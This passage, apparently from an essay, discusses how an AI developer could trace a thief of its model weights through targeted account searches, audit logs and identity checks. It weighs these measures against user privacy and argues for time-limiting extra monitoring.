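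The targeted methods are less intrusive and more likely to work. The developer can search for its own invented orders without reading anyone else's text, and it can match accounts against the intruder's addresses and payment details using data it already keeps for billing. A person needs to read conversations only from the few accounts that those searches flag, and a log of who read what would let an auditor check that nobody read other conversations.

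When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, it can ask users to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. This makes large groups of fake accounts more expensive to run. It also shuts out people with good reasons to hide their identity, such as a dissident who reaches Claude through a proxy because it isn't available in their country. Asking every customer for identification because of one theft would be hard to defend, since someone holding the stolen weights needs only one account and could open it with a stolen identity.

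The developer should also set an end date for any extra monitoring. The obvious choice is the end of the exposure window. Otherwise, customers can't tell whether a measure introduced to catch a thief has become permanent.
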